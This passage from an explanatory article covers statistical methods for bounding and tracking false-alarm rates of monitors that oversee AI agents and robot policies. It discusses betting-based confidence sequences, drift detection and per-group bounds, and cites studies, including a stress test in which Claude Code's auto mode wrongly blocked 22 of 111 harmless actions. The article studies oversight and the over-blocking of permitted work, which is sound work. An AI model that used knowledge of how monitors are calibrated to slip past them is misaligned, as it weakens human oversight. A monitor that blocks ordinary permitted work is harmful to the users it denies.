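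Calibrating on more sessions reduces the margin between the average false-alarm rate and the tolerance. In the invented test, with 300 sessions and a tolerance of 1%, the developer must use the highest harmless score as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate then averages 1 in 301, or 0.33%, about a third of the tolerance. With 1,050 sessions the developer can use the sixth-highest score, and the average rate rises to 0.57%. With 2,550 sessions it is 0.71%. The monitor raises more false alarms as a result, but it also catches any harmful sessions that score between the old threshold and the new one.

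In other cases the scores are too coarse. *PrefixGuard* sorts the state of an agent's run into a limited number of risk levels. At a false-alarm budget of 10%, 25 of its 48 monitor runs raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level during calibration that no permitted threshold could trigger an alert at that level. On another benchmark, τ²-Bench, one monitor caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. If more than a tenth of successful runs really do reach the highest level, more calibration data won't help, and the developer needs a score that distinguishes between runs at that level.

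## Keeping the bound valid after deployment

A bound can stop holding after release even if the developer computed it correctly. The operator may keep recomputing it as data come in and stop when the result looks good, which makes it more likely that a monitor with too many false alarms will pass. The users, the agent or the monitor may also change, so that the test data no longer represent the traffic.

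### Checking the bound every day

Suppose an operator samples harmless sessions every day, recomputes the exact 95% bound, and declares success the first day the bound is at or below 1%. The exact bound limits the chance of error to 5% only at a single sample size fixed in advance. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of declaring success approaches 100% as the checks continue, because the number of alarms will eventually fall far enough below its average.

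GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a Python package, points out that errors accumulate even faster across separate tests on fresh data. Weekly tests with a 5% error rate each have a 93% chance of producing at least one wrong conclusion in a year.

A confidence sequence avoids the problem by giving a bound for every sample size, calculated so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The operator can therefore check the bound after every session and stop at any time. One way to build such a sequence is to treat the test as a series of bets.

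### Betting against a rate of 1%

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The developer picks a lower rate to bet on, say 0.2%. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability of that session's outcome at a rate of 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%:

quiet session: 0.998 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.0081

false alarm: 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2

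If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate is below 1%.

Ville's inequality says how strong that evidence is. If a gambler starts with 1, can never go into debt, and has no bet that is favourable on average given everything that has happened so far, then

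P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Choosing when to stop cannot turn fair bets into favourable ones, so the gambler still ends with at most 1 on average. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would contribute more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the average, which is impossible. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Markov's inequality gives such a limit for a single variable, and Ville's inequality extends it to the whole path.

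The developer can therefore certify the monitor as soon as the money reaches 20. Without any alarms this takes 373 sessions, because 1.0081 multiplied by itself 373 times is just over 20. Each false alarm divides the money by five, and it takes about 200 more quiet sessions to make up the loss. A plan with a fixed number of sessions needs fewer:

| False alarms | Sessions needed by the betting test | Sessions in a plan fixed in advance |
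|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 299 |
| 1 | 574 | 473 |
| 2 | 775 | 628 |
| 3 | 976 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,378 | 1,049 |

The right-hand column applies only if the developer chose the row before the test. With the betting test, the developer can use whichever row the data reach first, and a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1% or more still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

The zero-alarm test is also a bet that the false-alarm rate is zero. Each quiet session multiplies the money by 1 ÷ 0.99, so it reaches 20 times the starting amount after 299 quiet sessions, but a single false alarm loses all of it. Betting on a rate of 0.2% instead takes 74 more quiet sessions to reach the same amount, but some of the money remains after a false alarm.

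The best bet depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 0.2%, a test that bets on 0.2% takes about 620 sessions on average. If the true rate is slightly above 0.5%, the same bet loses more from false alarms than it gains from the other sessions, and certification may take a very long time even though the monitor is well within the tolerance. A bet on 0.5% would suit such a monitor better, but it needs 595 sessions even without any alarms. A developer who is unsure can put half the money on each bet. The combined bet is still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies, and without alarms the total reaches 20 after 429 sessions. GLIDE uses the same idea with a continuous range of bets.

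The developer must set each stake before seeing the session's outcome, but may change it on the basis of earlier sessions. The developer may not start again with fresh money after a run of alarms, because that is a second attempt with its own 5% chance of error.

To turn the test into a confidence sequence, the developer runs one bet against every candidate rate, for example by always betting that the true rate is a fifth of the candidate. The upper bound after n sessions is the highest candidate rate whose bet has not yet reached 20. For small rates, the bound is about 3.7/n with no alarms and 9.8/n with three alarms, compared with 3.0/n and 7.8/n for a fixed plan. The bound is too low only if the bet against the true rate has reached 20, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

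### What the test assumes about dependence

Ville's inequality doesn't require independent sessions, because it depends only on each bet's expected payoff given the past. But the claim it supports is also about the false-alarm rate given the past. Let pₜ be the chance that session t produces a false alarm, given the outcomes of all earlier sessions. When the money reaches 20, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the average of pₜ over the sessions so far is below 1%.

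The gambler has no overall advantage if the pₜ average 1% or more, even if some sessions have a higher chance than others. Given the past, the expected multiplier for session t is about 1.0081 − 0.8081pₜ. For a given average of the pₜ, the product of these expected multipliers is largest when all the pₜ are equal, so it is at most 1 when that average is 1% or more.

This claim can be true without bounding the false-alarm rate for new users. Suppose 1% of users set off the monitor in every session and the rest never do. If the developer tests 373 sessions from one user, there is a 99% chance that all of them are quiet, in which case the money reaches 20. The conclusion is correct because this user's chance of an alarm is zero after the first quiet session, but the rate for a new user is still 1%.

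The developer can draw each session at random from all traffic, or use only one session per user, so that earlier outcomes do little to predict the next. Conditions that all sessions share, such as the day's news, remain a problem, and the bound then applies only to the days of the test.

### Betting within a single run

Some recent monitors are themselves betting tests, which bet on the steps of a single run and raise an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, 2026) and Cao and colleagues apply this method to control systems whose designers have supplied a safety score that should not rise on average. Their monitors bet that the score does rise on average. Cao and colleagues also tried their monitor on a robot policy. It took 0.43 milliseconds per step and, combined with a predefined intervention,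 reduced unsafe runs.

Cao and colleagues use Ville's inequality to bound the probability of a false alarm at any point in a single episode. If α is 5%, up to 5% of episodes that meet the safety condition can set off a false alarm, so a service with 1,000 such episodes a day could have 50 false alarms a day.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, apply betting to a coding agent. Their monitor stops runs that are likely to fail, so a false alarm is the stopping of a run that would have succeeded. It learns a set of readable rules about events such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. At each step the rules either fire or don't, and the evidence is multiplied by

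e^(λX) ÷ (1 − r + r · e^λ)

where X is 1 if the rules fire and 0 if not, r is a reference rate of firing, and λ is the size of the stake. The monitor may stop the run from step 50 on, if the evidence has reached 1/α.

Chen and colleagues ran a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent must fix real software bugs. They split the runs at random, 180 for learning and 120 for evaluation. In 31 of the 34 successful learning runs, the rules never fired on more than 68% of the steps so far, counting from step 50. In 59 of the 146 failed learning runs, that share never fell below 88%. They put the reference rate halfway, at 78%, and set α to 0.01. With their stake, each firing step multiplies the evidence by about 1.065 and each other step by about 0.77. Reaching 100 therefore takes at least 73 firing steps, and each step without firing cancels about four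 firing steps.

In the evaluation, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and saved 34% of the tokens. It also stopped 3 of 22 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. With so few successful runs, the exact 95% upper bound on that rate is 32%.

The α of 0.01 covers only the risk from betting, so the false-alarm rate can exceed 1%. The method also allows a share of successful runs, here 10%, in which the rules fire more often than the reference rate. Together, these limit the false-alarm rate to 11% if the reference rate is right for new runs, and three stopped runs out of 22 are compatible with that limit. Learning the rules and the reference rate from data adds uncertainty. With 34 successful learning runs, the simplified formula for the guarantee gives a limit of more than 36% at 95% confidence, even if the learned rules are perfectly stable.

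The guarantee assumes that old and new runs with the same outcome, success or failure, are exchangeable. The runs may depend on one another, but the new ones must not differ systematically from the old. A new agent version or a new type of task could break that assumption.

### A 5% target that became 26.5%

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show how far a monitor's false-alarm rate can miss its target on new tasks. They studied robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, in a simulator with ten basic tasks and many variants of each. They used validation data to set each monitor's threshold, aiming for false alarms on 5% of successful episodes, and then measured the rate on other episodes.

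A monitor that used the robot policy's internal representations had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5% over three repetitions, more than five times the target. A much simpler monitor, which measured how long the robot's hand had barely moved, also exceeded the target, with rates of 7.25% for one policy and 7.04% for another. A monitor based on disagreement among the policy's proposed actions fell below the target, at 2.3%.

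The complex monitor's test was harder. Each repetition held out three of the ten basic tasks, so the monitor was tested on tasks it had never seen, whereas the simple monitors were tested on new episodes of familiar tasks. This may explain much of the difference, but the monitors also differ in other ways. The 26.5% figure is uncertain because each repetition included only three new tasks. Gao's AgentDojo test, in which a certified threshold exceeded its tolerance, suggests the same kind of mismatch on a smaller scale.

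The 5% target was also too high if an alarm stops the robot and resets the task. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes before the unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit of stopping failures early. For the hand-movement monitor, which misses some failures and notices others late, the limit was 1.01% with one policy and 0.45% with the other. These limits depend on how often the robot fails, so they would change with a better or worse policy.

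### The stress test of auto mode

An independent test of Claude Code's auto mode found a false-alarm rate of 19.8%, about 50 times Anthropic's figure of 0.4%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the agent 128 requests for routine server work and examined the 253 actions that would have changed something. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 that were harmless.

The two figures come from very different populations. Anthropic sampled ordinary tool calls by its own employees. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that left the target, the scope or the risk unclear, and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" while similarly named jobs belong to other people. They also left out actions that only read data, which auto mode always allows. They call their test a targeted stress test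 and say the comparison shows how sensitive the results are to the workload, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

Both rates can be accurate for the traffic they were measured on. If 5% of harmless actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 1.4%.

The 111 harmless actions came from only four families of tasks:

| Task family | Harmless actions | Blocked | False-alarm rate |
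|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 57 | 6 | 10.5% |
| Restarting services | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| Deleting old branches | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Deleting old files in cloud storage | 4 | 1 | 25% |

More than half of the false blocks involved requests to restart services. Without that family of requests, the rate would have been 12.7%. The 32 requests in each family combined four levels of vagueness, four target sizes and two levels of risk, and used the same template and simulated environment.

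Ji and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole requests, which allows for correlation among actions within a request but not among requests within a family. Using the family as the cluster in Miller's formula gives a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 if the actions were independent. With four clusters, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 41%, so the 19.8% figure is weak evidence about server work in general. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses a similar grid of requests with 69 task families. It measures the behavior of agents rather than monitors, but testing a monitor on its tasks would provide many more clusters.

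The labels add some uncertainty too. A language model labelled each action as harmless or not, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

The test also shows how a change in the agent can alter the false-alarm rate. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, and 42 of the harmless actions were such edits. The classifier checked only the other 69 and blocked 22 of them (31.9%). Suppose a new version of the agent did the same work with shell commands instead of edits, and the classifier blocked those commands at the same rate. Without any change to the monitor, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 19.8% to 31.9%.

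### Which changes need a new test

Monitors with the same name can run on different models and prompts. Anthropic's March results come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Wu and colleagues later tested auto mode with gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. Anthropic also lets customers edit the lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions in the classifier's prompt. To identify what the developer tested, the test report should therefore record the monitor's model, prompt, settings and threshold, along with the agent's version and the source of the sessions.

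The user population can change without any new feature. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the built-in default on every plan with version 2.1.283. Before that, it was the default only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. People who never chose auto mode may work differently from those who did.

How much of the old evidence survives depends on the change:

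| Change | What the developer can reuse | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's model, prompt or inputs | Stored sessions, as a first check | The new monitor on fresh sessions |
| Threshold harder to cross, same scores | The old bound on the share of sessions with an alarm | Detection of harmful sessions |
| Agent's model, tools or system prompt | Tasks, but not the recorded sessions | The new agent on those tasks and on new ones |
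| New group of users | Bounds for the existing groups | Sessions from the new group |
| Definition of "harmless" | Stored sessions, after relabelling | More sessions if too few remain |

Developers can check a revised monitor with little effort by replaying stored sessions. If the revision adds no false alarms in 1,000 independent harmless sessions that the developer didn't use to write it, then with 95% confidence the false-alarm rate has risen by at most 0.3 percentage points for that kind of traffic. A replay can't show how the agent would respond to a new alarm, so the developer still needs some live sessions.

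### Watching for a rise

Some changes happen without warning, so the operator also needs to keep measuring the false-alarm rate. In the hypothetical service with 10,000 sessions a day, the operator could pick 1,000 sessions at random each day, before looking at the alarms, and have reviewers label only the ones that set off the monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would find about ten false alarms a day.

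To detect a rise, the gambler bets in the other direction, on a rate of 2% against the assumption that it is at most 1%. Each false alarm doubles the money, and each session without one multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. If the rate jumps to 2% on the first day, the money reaches 20 after about 765 sessions on average, which is less than a day's sample.

This test is slow to detect a rise in the false-alarm rate after a long good record. After a month at a rate of 0.5%, the gambler has lost so much money that the test would take more than seven weeks to detect a jump to 2%. GLIDE describes the same weakness in a test that averages over the whole history, and suggests averaging over recent batches only.

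Another remedy is to open a new betting account every day. Giacobbe and colleagues do something similar: they start new bets over time and raise the alarm when the total reaches the threshold. If the account for day d receives 1/(d(d + 1)) of the starting money, the shares add up to 1, so the 5% limit on the chance of a wrong conclusion covers the whole period. A jump to 2% on day 31 would then take about two and a half days to detect.

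Operators with few reviewers can have a model grade every session and use human labels to correct its estimate of the false-alarm rate. Suppose the grader finds false alarms in 1.3% of a week's sessions. Humans label a random 500 of those sessions and find false alarms in 0.8%, while the grader found them in 1.2% of the same 500. The grader's rate for the full week is 0.1 percentage points higher than its rate for the sample, and adding that difference to the human figure gives an estimate of 0.9%. GLIDE can also give the grader more or less weight, but it sets the weight using only earlier batches, because using the current batch would invalidate the bound.

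### Several groups of users

A small group of users can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the service as a whole. If security researchers produce a tenth of the harmless sessions, a 1% bound for the whole service guarantees only that their rate is at most 10%.

Suppose the operator wants separate bounds for ten groups and tests n harmless sessions from each. As with repeated attempts at a test, the operator divides the permitted 5% error by ten and computes each bound at 99.5% confidence. With no false alarms, each bound is then

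−ln(0.05 ÷ 10) ÷ n ≈ 5.3/n

compared with 3.0/n for a single group. Supporting a tolerance of 1% takes 528 quiet sessions per group, or 5,280 in all. With the betting test, the evidence for each group has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes 659 quiet sessions. The operator should define the groups before looking at the alarms, because someone who draws the lines afterwards can place the alarms wherever they do least damage to the claim.

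The correction is unnecessary if the operator makes only one claim, that every group is within the tolerance, and makes it only when all ten pass. If any group's rate is above 1%, that group passes its own 95% test at most 5% of the time, so the operator would make a false claim at most 5% of the time. Each group then needs 299 sessions without a false alarm. But a monitor with a rate of 0.1% in every group would have only a 5% chance of passing all ten tests. Allowing up to five false alarms in 1,050 sessions per group raises this chance to about 99%.

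### When the bound is breached

The upper bound may exceed the tolerance only because there are too few sessions, even if the false-alarm rate is acceptable. In that case, the operator should collect more sessions before making a claim. If the test for a rise reaches its threshold, the operator has evidence that the rate has exceeded the tolerance and should withdraw the claim.

The next step is to find out where the new false alarms come from. If they began with a release, the operator can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with the reviewer in Codex. If they come from one group or one kind of action, the operator can withdraw the claim for that part of the traffic and keep it for any other parts that have valid bounds of their own. It also helps to check a random sample of the labels, because a change in how reviewers judge alarms can look like a change in the monitor.

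Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harm through, so a milder response to each alarm may be better. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the robot make a short recovery movement instead of resetting the task, the extra loss from acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even so, on the two main sets of tasks, no monitor clearly produced a lower loss than never intervening. For a coding agent, the operator could replace a forced stop with a retry or a question to the user.

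After a repair, the developer has to test the monitor again on fresh sessions. The operator should write these rules down before deployment, including who may change the threshold and what happens while the new test runs. The operator also has to divide the permitted 5% error among the planned releases. With 12 releases a year, each release needs 546 quiet sessions instead of 299.
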